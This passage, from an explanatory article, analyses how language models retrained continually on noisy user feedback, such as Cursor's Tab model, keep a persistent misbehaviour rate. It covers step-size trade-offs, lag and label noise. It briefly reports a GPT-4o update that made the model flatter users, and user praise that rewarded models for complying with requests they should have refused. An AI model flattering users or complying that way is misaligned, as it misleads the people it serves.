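# Persistent residual misbehaviour in models continually updated on noisy user feedback

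## How a deployed model is updated on user feedback

A language model is a program with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, that determine how probable each response is for a given input. Developers set the parameters by training the model. Most developers then freeze the model, release it and start on a successor. A few companies instead release the model, record what users do with its output, adjust the parameters slightly to favour the kinds of response users seemed to prefer, and release the updated model within hours or weeks. They repeat this process with no planned end.

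Stochastic approximation is the branch of statistics that studies how to find or follow a target by making repeated small corrections based on noisy measurements. Its results imply that a model continually updated on noisy user feedback does not settle if the corrections stay the same size. Some error persists however long the updating continues, and some bad responses persist with it. Residual misbehaviour is the long-run rate of bad responses, whatever their cause.

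### Rewards, gradients and anchors

Fine-tuning is further training of a model that already works. Developers start with the parameters from an earlier, much larger round of training and adjust them using a smaller set of examples or feedback. When the feedback is a score, it is called the reward, and reinforcement learning means training a model to increase its average reward. The score may come from a paid rater, a program that runs tests, another model, or a user pressing a key.

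Policy gradient methods turn rewards into changes of parameters. The policy is the model seen as a rule for picking actions at random with certain probabilities. The model acts, each action earns a reward, and the method shifts the parameters so that actions with high rewards become more probable and actions with low rewards less so. In symbols, the gradient of the average reward J is

∇J = average of [ R × ∇ log π(action | situation) ]

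where R is the reward, π is the probability the model gives to the action, and ∇ marks the direction in which to move the parameters so that a quantity rises fastest. Nobody has to know why a user liked a response. A score and a probability are enough.

The average in that formula is taken over actions from the current model, and data of this kind are called on-policy. Each update changes the model slightly, so the old records contain actions from the previous version. A developer who wants fresh on-policy data from real users therefore has to deploy each new version to them.

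Developers often add an anchor, a penalty for moving away from a fixed reference model, usually the one they started from. The standard penalty is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. Developers estimate it by sampling responses from the new model, dividing each response's probability under the new model by its probability under the reference, and averaging the logarithms of these ratios. The penalty is zero when the two models agree. Training then maximises the reward minus β times the penalty, where β is a constant chosen by the developer. If β is large, the feedback hardly changes the model. Setting β to zero removes the penalty, so only the feedback constrains the model.

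### Cursor Tab

Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, has the best-documented loop of this sort. Its Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit after every keystroke or cursor movement, and the programmer accepts a displayed prediction by pressing Tab. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, published by Cursor on 12 September 2025) describes how the company trains the model on those keypresses.

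The Cursor team wanted to show users fewer wrong suggestions, which are distracting. A better model only partly solves this, because sometimes the code on the screen does not contain enough information for anyone to guess what comes next, and the model should then suggest nothing. One solution is a separate filter. GitHub Copilot, a rival assistant, had one in 2022, according to an analysis by Parth Thakkar that Jackson and colleagues cite. A small statistical model with 11 inputs scored each situation, and Copilot skipped the suggestion if the score fell below 15%. The Cursor team preferred to change the Tab model itself so that it would stop producing poor suggestions.

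Their example of a reward goes as follows. Suppose a suggestion is worth showing if the user has at least a 25% chance of accepting it. The model earns 0.75 for a suggestion that the user accepts, −0.25 for one that the user rejects, and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is *a*, showing the suggestion earns on average

0.75*a* − 0.25(1 − *a*) = *a* − 0.25

which is positive exactly when *a* is above 25%. Below that point silence pays better, so a model that maximises this reward makes a suggestion only when acceptance is at least 25% likely. The two numbers matter because of where they put the break-even point; 0.9 and −0.1 would put it at 10%. The model never has to output an estimate of *a*. Jackson and colleagues presume that some such estimate forms inside it and leave that to the training. The reward they use in production is more complicated, since it also takes account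 of the size of a suggestion and of the chance to jump elsewhere in the code and suggest more.

The same algebra illustrates how little a developer can learn from one keypress (this calculation is not a Cursor result). The average reward for showing a suggestion is *a* − 0.25, but each reward is either 0.75 or −0.25, with a variance of *a*(1 − *a*). At the threshold, the average is zero and the standard deviation is about 0.43. A developer would need roughly 7,700 showings to tell a type of suggestion that users accept 26% of the time from one at 25%, with a margin of two standard errors.

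Cursor's Tab handles over 400 million requests a day. The company needs 1.5 to 2 hours to roll out a checkpoint (one saved version of the parameters) and collect the data for the next training step. At that rate, it would go through 12 to 16 checkpoints a day, each handling an average of at least 25 million requests, though many of those requests don't result in a suggestion being shown.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If the 28% is a relative increase and the number of requests stayed the same, the number of accepted suggestions barely changed, since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01. For example, if users accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions from the old model and rejected 70, the new model would show 79 in the same situations, of which users would accept about 30 and reject about 49. The gain is therefore almost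 entirely in fewer interruptions, which was the team's aim. Both published figures compare one model with its predecessor, so they don't show how much behaviour varies from checkpoint to checkpoint.

### Who else does this

Few loops of this kind are publicly documented. Jackson and colleagues called their approach unusual in 2025, when most other providers of language models trained on fixed datasets or used paid labellers, and released a named model every few months. In *Position*, Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026) still treat freezing systems after training as the norm for reinforcement learning in general, and argue that systems which keep receiving a reward signal should never stop learning. Their main commercial example besides Tab is the ride-hailing company Lyft, which in 2021 deployed an algorithm that assigns drivers to riders and updates itself from the outcomes of its matches.

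Cursor extended the method from Tab to Composer, its model for longer coding tasks, with a new checkpoint as often as every five hours. Evidence on large general-purpose chatbots is thinner. *Grok 4.20 Is Live*, a blog post by the retailer Basenor, reports that xAI's Grok 4.20 received weekly updates from real-world usage in early 2026. The source is weak, and its description could cover anything from a live training loop to engineers reading complaints.

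Copilot follows the more common arrangement. GitHub trains the model behind Copilot's edit suggestions by reinforcement learning, but the reward comes from a large reasoning model that grades each suggestion against criteria that staff keep revising. For ordinary code completion, GitHub's *The road to better completions* announced a new custom model with a 12% higher acceptance rate. Developer feedback also influenced that work, which reached users as a distinct new version.

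The detailed description of Cursor's Tab loop is more than a year old, and it is unclear whether Tab still retrains at that pace in late 2026. ChangeRadar's price-tracking page, *Cursor*, still listed Tab completions among the product's features in September 2026. *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported that the product took the name Grok Build at the end of November. Other companies could copy the loop in any case. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* offers an open-source version, which puts the updated model into production only if a comparison on live users shows a higher acceptance rate.

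Some users' feedback may be excluded from training. In November 2026, after an intruder stole some training data, Cursor explained in *An update on our recent security incident* that the stolen records of coding sessions came from users outside its Privacy Mode, and that it had permission to train on those records. If the Tab loop follows the same rule, people who use Privacy Mode receive a model shaped by other people's reactions.

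### The update rule and its step size

Leaving out refinements, every loop of this kind repeats one line of arithmetic:

new parameters = old parameters − η × noisy gradient

or, for the nth update, θₙ₊₁ = θₙ − η gₙ. The gradient gₙ points in the direction in which the loss rises. The loss here is the reward with its sign reversed, plus the anchor penalty if there is one, so subtracting the gradient raises the reward. The step size η, which machine-learning engineers also call the learning rate, sets how far one update moves the parameters for a given gradient. The gradient is noisy because it comes from a finite sample of users on a particular afternoon, some of whom accepted a bad suggestion or dismissed a good one. Its variance around its average, σ², is the gradient noise. Large samples reduce it without removing it. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time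 RL*, found the objective noisy even with on-policy data, and needed large batches to see progress.

The mathematics of such updates goes back to Robbins and Monro (1951), in *A Stochastic Approximation Method*. One of their problems is close to Tab's. An experimenter wants the level of some stimulus, say the dose of a drug, to which a given share α of subjects respond, but each trial yields only a yes or a no. Robbins and Monro start from a guess x and correct it after every trial:

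xₙ₊₁ = xₙ + ηₙ(α − yₙ)

where yₙ is 1 for a response and 0 for none. With α at 25%, a response lowers the dose by 0.75ηₙ and a non-response raises it by 0.25ηₙ. Those are the two numbers in Cursor's example with the signs reversed, and for the same reason, since the corrections balance when the yes-answers make up a quarter of the total.

Robbins and Monro proved that x converges to the right dose if the step sizes shrink in a particular way:

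η₁ + η₂ + η₃ + … = ∞, while η₁² + η₂² + η₃² + … is finite.

Steps of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on satisfy both conditions. What each one secures is visible in the proof. Let bₙ be the average squared distance from the target. A single update changes it by

bₙ₊₁ − bₙ = ηₙ²eₙ − 2ηₙdₙ

The first term is the harm from noise. In it, eₙ is the average squared size of the raw correction, which stays below a fixed ceiling because the responses are bounded. The second term is the benefit from the pull towards the target, where dₙ is larger the further x tends to be from the target. If the squared steps have a finite sum, the total harm from noise is also finite. The steps themselves need an infinite sum so that the pull can move the guess all the way to the target, however far away it starts. Steps of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on add up to only 1, so a guess that starts five units away would stop well short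 of the target.

In *General Bounds and Finite Time Improvement for KW Stoch. Approx. Alg*, Broadie, Cicek and Zeevi (2010) study a related method that searches for a maximum. They describe this second requirement as the ability to "cover" any distance from the starting point. Their conditions on the steps are looser than the 1951 conditions. Roughly, the steps should shrink to zero, but slowly enough that the method can still cover any distance.

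A constant step size fails even the looser version. Its steps sum to infinity, so the model can reach a target at any distance, but their squares also sum to infinity, so noise never stops causing errors. In *On Stochastic Approximation*, Dvoretzky considered self-correcting schemes interesting because any mistake tends to disappear in the limit. Under a constant step, each old mistake still fades, but new ones of the same typical size keep replacing it.

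Developers have a good reason to accept this. At 12 checkpoints a day (again an illustration), a step size that shrinks as 1/n falls within a year to less than one four-thousandth of its first value, and the model practically stops learning. A deployed model has to keep learning because its target changes. Behdin and colleagues give four reasons for this: the system's own output changes the people who use it, the world changes for unrelated reasons, developers revise what they want, and situations arise that the training never contained. Jackson and colleagues do not state the step size behind Tab, but a loop meant to keep learning from this week's code cannot let its step size shrink towards zero.

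### Misbehaviour and the three long-run errors

Users are affected by the misbehaviour rate, p, rather than by the model's distance from a target in parameter space. This rate is the share of responses, on a stated set of inputs, that break a stated rule. The rule and the inputs must be explicit enough for somebody to measure the rate, as in "suggests code with a known security hole, on requests that involve passwords". "Gives bad suggestions" is too vague. Even a small rate can mean many incidents. If a Tab-like system produced one response for each of 400 million daily requests, a rate of 0.1% would amount to 400,000 breaches a day.

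Rejection by users is a poor substitute for p. Under the example reward, a perfectly trained Tab model would correctly show some suggestions that users reject three times out of four, so a low accept rate need not indicate misbehaviour. Users can also accept code without noticing that it is insecure, so a model with a high accept rate may still be misbehaving.

Three things keep a continually updated model away from the parameters its developer would want, and a simple sum separates them. Take the average position that the model would occupy if the same training ran many times with different chance reactions from users. Then

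model − what the developer wants = (model − its average position) + (average position − what feedback currently rewards) + (what feedback currently rewards − what the developer wants)

The first bracket is noise, the scatter that persists because the step size is constant. The second is lag, how far a slowly adapting model trails a moving target. The third is feedback bias, a consistent gap between what users reward and what the developer intends, as when a 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o made the model flatter its users. The classical theorems assume there is no feedback bias. *Convergence Rates for Stochastic Approximation* (2023), a modern treatment, includes the condition that each measurement is unbiased, meaning that its errors average to zero around the quantity the experimenter wants to measure. Users' accepts and rejects may not meet that condition, and when they don't, more data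 brings the model closer to the wrong point.

Because the noise is defined to average to zero, the expected squared error is the variance of the noise plus the square of the sum of the lag and the bias. The developer's most direct control is the step size, η. Making it smaller reduces the noise and increases the lag, but does not change the bias.

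## Why a constant step size leaves a permanent noise floor

The noise floor is the scatter that remains however long training continues with a constant step size. It appears even in the simplest case, with one parameter, a fixed target and feedback that is correct on average.

### One parameter and a fixed target

Let x be the distance between the parameter and its target. Close to the target the loss is roughly a parabola, ½μx², with slope μx. The restoring rate μ is how strongly the average update pulls the parameter back per unit of distance. A measured gradient equals this slope plus a random error ξ, which averages to zero and has variance σ². The update rule becomes

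xₙ₊₁ = (1 − ημ)xₙ − ηξₙ

Each update removes a fraction ημ of the old error and adds a new random one. The two are independent, so their variances add. With V for the variance of x,

Vₙ₊₁ = (1 − ημ)²Vₙ + η²σ²

V stops changing once each update adds as much variance as it removes. Setting Vₙ₊₁ equal to Vₙ and solving gives the floor:

V = ησ² / (μ(2 − ημ))

which is about ησ²/2μ when ημ is small. The starting point and the number of updates have both dropped out, so further training does not help. The formula holds only while ημ is below 2. Beyond that, each correction overshoots the target by more than the distance it was correcting, and the errors grow. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?*, derive the same limit for models with many parameters, where the most sharply curved direction sets it.

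For illustration, let μ = 1, σ² = 1 and η = 0.01, values not taken from any real system. The variance floor is 0.01/1.99, or about 0.005, so the parameter is typically 0.07 from its target. Halving the step size halves the variance but reduces the typical distance only to 0.05.

A smaller step also slows recovery. Suppose one bad batch of feedback knocks the parameter off course, and each later update removes 1% of the remaining displacement. After 100 updates, 37% of it is left. In general, reaching that level takes about 1/(ημ) updates. At 12 updates a day, one per checkpoint, 100 updates take about eight days, and a quarter of the step size would stretch that to 33. The noise floor multiplied by the recovery time is σ²/2μ², which does not depend on η, so changing the step size improves one only by worsening the other. To improve both, the developer has to reduce the gradient noise, for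 instance by collecting more feedback before each update.

A decaying step size removes the floor. If the nth step is 1/(μn), the update rule becomes a running average of all the noisy measurements so far, and the variance after n updates is σ²/(μ²n). In the illustration, it falls to 0.005 after 200 updates and to 0.0001 after 10,000. Lauand and Meyn (2024), in *Revisiting Step-Size Assumptions in Stochastic Approximation*, prove convergence for steps that shrink as 1/n^ρ with any ρ between 0 and 1, a wider range than Robbins and Monro's conditions allow. The squared error shrinks at least in proportion to the step. However, a decaying step size also causes the near-halt in learning described earlier. After 10,000 updates at 1/n, halving a new disturbance takes another 10,000.

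### The floor in language-model training

Developers can see a very similar floor when they train a language model from scratch. Many use a warmup-stable-decay schedule, in which the step size rises briefly, stays constant for most of the run and falls at the end. The loss improves slowly during the constant phase. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) describes it improving much faster as soon as the step size starts to fall, and *Universal Dynamics of Warmup Stable Decay* (2026) describes this pattern as typical.

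The usual explanation comes from Wen and colleagues, who describe the loss as a river valley. The model moves slowly along the river while noise bounces it between the steep banks. *Through the River* (2025) attributes the late drop in loss to the end of this bouncing, and notes that training at a constant step size cannot achieve this drop alone. The loss therefore understates the model's progress while the step size is high.

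A drop in loss when the step size starts to decay is weak evidence by itself that the decay caused it, because developers often change other things at the same time. In the training of a Tamil model, *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), the loss fell when the decay began, but the team had also switched to a new data mix and doubled the context length, so the effects of the three changes can't be separated from the loss curve.

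The noise floor raises the average loss by ½μV, which is about ησ²/4. If each update averages over B examples, σ² is proportional to 1/B, so the extra loss should depend only on the ratio of step size to batch size, η/B. Zhou and colleagues tested this more cleanly by training small language models of 93 and 170 million parameters at a constant step size and changing the settings partway through. They cut the step size to a sixteenth in one run, multiplied the batch size by 16 in another, and in a third cut the step size to a quarter and multiplied the batch size by four. All three changes reduced η/B by a factor of 16, and the three loss curves were nearly identical. A fourth run, in which they only cut the step size to a quarter, reduced η/B by a factor of four and followed a visibly different path.

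That is good evidence that noise sets the late training loss. It does not confirm the one-parameter formula in detail, because Zhou and colleagues used an optimiser that rescales each parameter's updates, and they say their theory cannot fully explain why runs with different batch schedules end up on the same curve. Their models also learned from fixed text, not user feedback, so the noise came only from which examples were in each batch.

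### Where the average settles

With a constant step size, the parameter never converges to a single value, but its probability distribution settles into a fixed form called the stationary distribution. If a developer ran a thousand copies of the same loop with different random noise in the feedback, each copy would keep moving, but the share of copies at any given distance from the target would eventually stop changing.

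Zhang and Xie (2026), in *Steady-State Convergence of Stochastic Approximation*, show this noise floor in Q-learning, a method that estimates the long-run value of each available action. They ran 300,000 updates and plotted the last 5,000 estimates. These formed a cloud around the correct answer, and larger steps gave wider clouds. For smooth problems, they prove that the cloud approaches a bell curve as the step size η shrinks, with a width proportional to √η, as the formula for V implies.

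If the errors in the illustration followed a bell curve, about one checkpoint in 22 would be more than 0.14 from the target. Because each position keeps 99% of the previous error, a developer would be more likely to see several such checkpoints in a row than a single one.

Zhang and Xie's clouds were also slightly off centre. Even when the feedback is unbiased, the long-run average position usually misses the target by an amount that depends on the step size. This happens for two reasons.

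One reason is that real losses are not exact parabolas. Suppose the slope is μx + ½κx², so that the loss rises more steeply on the right of the target than on the left (κ is positive). Once the cloud has settled, the average update must be zero, otherwise the cloud would still be moving. Writing m for the average of x, and ignoring a tiny m² term,

μm + ½κV = 0, so m = −κV/2μ ≈ −κησ²/4μ²

The parameter spends more time on the gentler side, and the offset is proportional to η. With κ = 1 in the illustration, the offset is −0.0025, which is small compared with a typical fluctuation of 0.07.

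The other reason is that successive batches of feedback resemble each other. For example, programmers working in one language might dominate the feedback for several updates in a row, and their feedback might both pull harder than average and push the parameter to the right. The strong pull in a later update then acts on a parameter that earlier updates have already pushed to the right. This correlates the strength of the pull with the position of the parameter, so the average of their product differs from the product of their averages. The displacement from recent pushes is proportional to η, and so is the resulting offset. This offset arises even when the average slope is a straight line.

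Allmeier and Gast (2024), in *Computing the Bias of Constant-step Stochastic Approximation with Markovian Noise*, prove that the long-run average equals the target plus ηV* plus terms of order η², where V* is a fixed vector they show how to compute. Their proof covers data that depends on the learner's current parameters, as it would if users reacted differently to each new checkpoint, but it requires the average update to be smooth. Where the average update has a kink at the target, the offset can be of order √η, which is comparable to the fluctuations. Zhang and Xie show that Q-learning has such a kink when two actions tie for best.

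### Averaging and extrapolation

A developer can keep the constant step size and use Polyak-Ruppert averaging, which replaces the latest parameters with their average over many updates. When N is much larger than the recovery time, the average over N updates has a variance of about σ²/(μ²N), the same as under the decaying 1/n step. Allmeier and Gast prove that averaging drives the variance to zero but does not remove the offset.

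The longer the average runs, the more the offset matters. In the illustration, 10,000 updates reduce the average's random error to 0.01, which is still four times the offset of 0.0025. The offset would become the larger error only after 160,000 updates, or more than 36 years at 12 a day, and averaging for that long works only if the target stays fixed. The offset therefore has little practical importance in a smooth problem like this one, but a sharper asymmetry, a kink or strongly correlated feedback could make it matter much sooner.

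Richardson-Romberg extrapolation removes most of the offset. The developer runs the loop at two step sizes, η and 2η, averages each run and combines the results as

2 × (average at η) − (average at 2η)

The first average sits near target + ηV* and the second near target + 2ηV*, so subtracting the second from twice the first cancels these offsets and leaves an error of order η². *Bias and Extrapolation in Markovian Linear Stochastic Approximation with Constant Stepsizes* (2022) and *Strong Gaussian Approximation of Constant Learning Rate SGD* (2026) both use the same stream of data for the two runs. The random error of a long average hardly depends on the step size, so the combination has about the same variance as a single run when the data is shared, and would have about five times as much with separate data. *Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2026) likewise finds that the corrected estimate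 converges as fast as the ordinary average.

If the two runs share user feedback, at most one of them can learn on-policy from any given reaction, because users react to the version they see. The theorems also assume a single target, but large neural networks have many parameter settings with similar losses. The two runs could end up near different settings, and a weighted difference of the two would not be guaranteed to work at all.

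Lauand, Kontoyiannis and Meyn (2025) say in *The case for and against fixed step-size* that whether to use a constant step depends on the task. They favour it for minimising a loss when the noise does not depend on the parameters, because the gradient then averages to zero along the path. In reinforcement learning, they expect an offset of order η with or without averaging, and prefer a decaying step. Loops like Cursor's are reinforcement learning, but they cannot use a decaying step because their target moves.

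### Random errors in the feedback

So far σ² has stood for noise from any source. Some of it comes from users who press the wrong key, misread a suggestion or accept it by habit. The effect of these mistakes depends on their form.

If each reward is the true value plus a random error that averages to zero, the policy gradient stays correct on average and only its variance grows, as *On Training in Imagination* (2026) proves. Binary feedback behaves differently. Let the true reward r be 1 for a good response and 0 for a bad one, and let each reward flip to the opposite value with probability ε. The average observed reward is then

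(1 − ε)r + ε(1 − r) = ε + (1 − 2ε)r

The added ε is the same for every response, so it doesn't affect the average gradient. The factor (1 − 2ε) shrinks the gap between good and bad responses, which lowers the restoring rate from μ to (1 − 2ε)μ. The noise floor, ησ²/2μ, therefore rises by a factor of 1/(1 − 2ε), and recovery from disturbances slows by the same factor. To restore the original speed, a developer has to increase the step size by that factor too, which raises the floor to 1/(1 − 2ε)² times its original value.

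| Flip rate ε | Signal left | Floor at the same step size | Floor at the same speed of recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.8 | × 1.25 | × 1.56 |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | × 1.67 | × 2.78 |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | × 2.5 | × 6.25 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | × 5 | × 25 |

These factors are illustrative and hold σ² fixed, which is right when about half the rewards are positive. If users accept 25% of suggestions, flips at ε = 0.3 raise the observed rate to 40% and the variance of each reward from 0.19 to 0.24. The two factors would then be nearer 3.2 and 8. With σ² fixed, collecting 6.25 times as many reactions per update would restore both the old floor and the old speed at ε = 0.3. A product with hundreds of millions of requests a day may be able to collect that much feedback, at least for common situations.

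Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, asked whether flipped rewards only slow learning or also change where it ends. They studied GRPO, a method that samples several answers to one prompt and rewards each according to how it compares with the group. They defined J as the chance that a good answer earns a reward minus the chance that a bad one does, which equals 1 − 2ε when both kinds of error occur at the same rate ε. In their equations, bad answers die out if J is positive and take over if it is negative. The team then trained a three-billion-parameter model on Python tasks with artificial errors in the rewards, and accuracy on unseen tasks switched from rising to falling as J fell below zero.

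They summarise the case of positive J as "rate, not fate", meaning that noise slows the decline in bad answers but doesn't prevent it. With perfect rewards, the share of bad answers eventually falls as 1/t², where t is the number of updates. If some good answers go unrewarded, it falls only as 1/t, so each tenfold reduction late in training multiplies the total number of updates by ten rather than by about three. The equations follow only the average update, so they leave out the noise floor. They also leave out the anchor.

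### When random errors move the target

An anchor changes the conclusion, because flips weaken the reward without weakening the penalty. For a plain reward with a KL anchor of strength β, the best attainable odds of a good answer are

odds = (odds under the reference model) × exp((1 − 2ε)/β)

Suppose the reference model gives good answers 90% of the time and β is 0.5. The optimum has 1.5% bad answers with clean rewards and 4.8% at ε = 0.3, the same increase that would come from making the anchor 2.5 times as strong. No number of updates or choice of step size removes this difference.

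El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, prove the corresponding result for GRPO. As long as the rewards carry some signal, the trained model still beats its reference, but it settles at a strictly lower success rate than it would with clean rewards. They correct for this by estimating how often each kind of error occurs and rescaling the rewards accordingly. With existing reward models, this raised accuracy by up to 6.7 percentage points on mathematics and 1.5 on code. The correction restores the correct target, but it cannot recover lost information, and rescaling a weak signal also amplifies its noise.

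Training on preferences has a similar problem. People compare two responses, and the usual logistic loss, −log s(z), depends on the gap z between the model's scores for the preferred and the rejected response, where s converts z into a probability. The ideal gap is infinite if everyone agrees and every label is right, but if a share ε of the labels is wrong, it is the gap at which s(z) = 1 − ε. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) confirmed this in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* on a toy problem, where the learned preference converged on 1 − ε.

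They also applied Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains the language model itself on such pairs, to the toy problem. With β = 0.5 and a reference model that finds both responses equally likely, the formula gives optimal odds of 16 to 1 in favour of the better response when 20% of labels are wrong, and 2.25 to 1 when 40% are wrong. At 40%, the model would give the worse response 31% of the time even after unlimited training.

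The two responses stay in the correct order as long as fewer than half the labels are wrong. Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues prove in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) that getting the order right is enough for training to improve on the reference model. They also describe losses that avoid the shift. If the loss for a gap z and the loss for −z always sum to the same constant, random flips multiply the whole loss by (1 − 2ε) and add a constant, so the minimum stays where it was.

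### Preference labels and user dialogues

Nishimori and colleagues tested this on a three-billion-parameter Llama model, flipping a chosen share of its training labels at random. They measured the win rate, which is how often GPT-4o-mini judged the trained model's answer more helpful than a reference answer. On Anthropic's HH dialogues, DPO's win rate was 84.5% with no added flips, and 81.8%, 81.5% and 79.6% at flip rates of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. On UltraFeedback, it fell from 60.3% to 55.5%. The win rate fell less with their sigmoid loss, one of those that resist flips, from 85.8% to 82.1% on HH and from 63.3% to 60.7% on UltraFeedback.

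Wang and colleagues found much steeper declines, also with a three-billion-parameter Llama model and the HH data. DPO's win rate fell from 85.4% to 80.4% at a flip rate of 0.2 and to 69.8% at 0.4. The choice of opponent may explain part of the difference. They compared each model with its own state before preference training, so a 50% win rate means the training brought no improvement. Against a fixed reference answer, a model can do well through abilities it had before that training. Their corrected loss held up better, with win rates of 90.8% at a flip rate of 0 and 85.6% at 0.4.

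In both experiments, the data may already contain wrong labels at a flip rate of zero. Wang and colleagues put the share of wrong labels in real preference datasets at 20% to 40%, and Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, cite estimates above 25% for the HH data. If a quarter of the labels are already wrong, flipping 40% of all labels at random raises the wrong share to 45% and leaves a tenth of the signal that clean labels would provide.

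Win rates stay above 50% even with so little signal, which fits Im and Li's theory. They prove that a model still ranks almost all new pairs correctly at flip rates approaching one half, provided the two kinds of examples are well separated and the data is plentiful. Harder distinctions need far more data, and these are likely to include rare kinds of misbehaviour, on which users seldom give feedback. All these experiments trained a model once on a fixed dataset, so they measure the weaker signal and the displaced optimum but provide little evidence about fluctuation under continual updates.

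Feedback from conversations is harder to interpret than a label or a keypress. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) studied two large collections of real chats, WildChat and LMSYS, and annotated 109 conversations by hand. Users often reacted to the previous answer, especially late in a conversation, but mostly by rephrasing, correcting or asking for more. Praise was rare, and some of it rewarded the model for complying with requests it should have refused. Such errors are consistent rather than random.

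Annotating by hand is too slow for a training loop, so Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini look for feedback automatically. On the fully annotated conversations, 61% of the messages it flagged were feedback, and it found only 36% of all the feedback. If a developer relies on such a detector, the training data will contain the detector's mistakes as well as the users'.

Training on the result had mixed effects. Liu and colleagues used KTO, a method that learns from single responses marked good or bad, to encourage responses that users had praised and discourage those they had complained about. After training on the LMSYS chats, Vicuna-7B's score stayed at 6.09 on MT-Bench, a set of short questions, but fell from 26.0 to 21.3 on the harder WildBench. Mistral-7B, which started out weaker, improved on MT-Bench from 3.09 to 3.88 with the LMSYS chats and to 5.08 with WildChat.

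The content of the complaints did not reliably help either. The team had GPT-4o-mini rewrite the criticised answers, from scratch or using the user's complaint, and fine-tuned both models on the rewrites. Including the complaint raised MT-Bench scores in three of four comparisons but lowered WildBench scores in all four. The chats came from other, mostly older models, so none of this training was on-policy. A loop like Cursor's avoids that problem because it collects reactions to its own current checkpoint. Its signal is also much simpler, though a single keypress carries less information about what was wrong.

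## Following a moving target: lag against noise

So far we have assumed a fixed target. In a deployed product the target moves, and the model lags behind it. A larger step size shortens this lag but raises the noise floor, so the developer has to compromise between the two.

### Why a shrinking step size loses the target

Suppose the target moves by Δ in the same direction between updates. With a step size of 1/(μn), the parameter is the average of all noisy readings of the target so far. The average of n evenly spaced positions is their midpoint, so the parameter trails the target by about nΔ/2. If Δ = 0.01, for example, the lag is 50 after 10,000 updates and still growing. By then, averaging has removed almost all the noise, so the parameter is a very precise estimate of the target's average position so far.

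Kumar, Borkar and Shetty (2019), in *Non-asymptotic Error Bounds For Constant Stepsize Stochastic Approximation For Tracking Mobile Agents*, describe the general problem as one of time scales. A shrinking step slows the learner until the target moves faster than it can follow. They point out that Polyak-Ruppert averaging over a whole run fails for the same reason, since a running average is itself an update rule with a step of 1/(n+1). A developer could periodically restart the shrinking schedule or adjust the step automatically, but both add complexity, and engineers often settle for a well-chosen constant step.

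Yuan, Ying and Sayed (2016), in *On the Influence of Momentum Acceleration on Online Learning*, add a practical argument for the constant step size. The loss seldom captures the developer's problem exactly, so reaching its exact minimum may not be worth much effort. A small permanent error is often acceptable if it allows fast adaptation.

### The tracking bound

With a constant step size, each update closes a fraction ημ of the gap between the parameter and the target, and then the target moves on by Δ. The gap stops growing once these two changes are equal:

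ημ × lag = Δ, so lag = Δ/(ημ)

This is the distance the target covers in one recovery time, 1/(ημ). Madden, Becker and Dall'Anese (2020), in *Bounds for the tracking error of first-order online optimization methods*, prove that without noise the long-run lag of the plain update rule never exceeds this distance, for any step size up to a limit set by the curvature. They also show that this bound cannot be improved, using the example of a parabola that slides along a line at constant speed while the parameter trails it by exactly this distance.

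Cutler, Drusvyatskiy and Harchaoui (2021), in *Stochastic Optimization under Distributional Drift*, combine lag and noise in one bound. After t updates, the expected squared distance from the target is at most

(1 − ημ)ᵗ × (starting distance)² + 2 × [ησ²/μ + (Δ/ημ)²]

The starting error fades within a few recovery times, but the noise and drift terms persist. The noise term, ησ²/μ, has the same form as the noise floor for a fixed target, and the drift term is the square of the lag. A larger step size increases the noise term and reduces the drift term.

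The bound holds when the gradients are unbiased, the loss curves upwards everywhere with curvature between μ and some larger value L, and the step size is at most 1/(2L). Neural networks don't have such a loss, except perhaps close to a good setting of the parameters, so for language models the bound is only a guide to how the error scales. It assumes little about the drift. The target can move in any direction, as long as its average squared movement per update is at most Δ². Cutler and colleagues also extend the result to targets that move in response to the model.

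An expected error is an average over many runs, but a deployed loop runs only once, so Cutler and colleagues also prove a bound for single runs. If very large feedback errors and very large movements of the target are rare enough, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the squared distance is at most a constant multiple of the same noise and drift terms, multiplied by 1 + ln(1/δ). For δ = 1%, the factor 1 + ln(1/δ) is 5.6. The bound applies to one chosen moment, so a developer should expect a few checkpoints over a year to exceed it.

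To find the best step size, ignore the starting error and the common factor of 2, and set the derivative of ησ²/μ + (Δ/ημ)² to zero:

σ²/μ − 2Δ²/(μ²η³) = 0, so η = (2Δ²/μσ²)^(1/3)

At this step size, the noise term is exactly twice the drift term, and their sum is about 1.9 × (Δσ²/μ²)^(2/3). Because of the cube root, the best step size changes slowly with the conditions. If the target moves eight times as fast, the best step size is only four times as large.

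The formula is valid only when it gives a step below the limit of 1/(2L), which happens when Δ/σ is below √(μ/16L³). Cutler and colleagues call this the low drift-to-noise regime, and in it the developer does better with a step smaller than the largest the curvature allows. In the high drift-to-noise regime, the target moves so fast that the formula gives a step above the limit. The best permitted step is then the limit itself, which is about as large as the best step would be without noise. Well inside this regime, nearly all the error is lag.

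Loops like Cursor's are probably in the low regime most of the time, because two hours of keypresses make a noisy batch and programmers' needs change little in that time. An exception would be the day a popular library releases an incompatible version.

### Steady drift and random walks

The bound depends only on how far the target moves per update. For a single parameter with a parabolic loss, we can calculate the exact error, which depends heavily on whether the movements accumulate or tend to cancel out.

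If the target drifts steadily, the lag adds to the noise floor from the previous section:

squared error ≈ ησ²/2μ + (Δ/ημ)²

Setting the derivative to zero gives η = (4Δ²/μσ²)^(1/3).

If the target follows a random walk instead, each movement is independent of the earlier ones, averages zero and has variance q. No consistent lag builds up, because the target is as likely to turn back as to go on. Each movement simply adds variance to the gap, just as the noise does:

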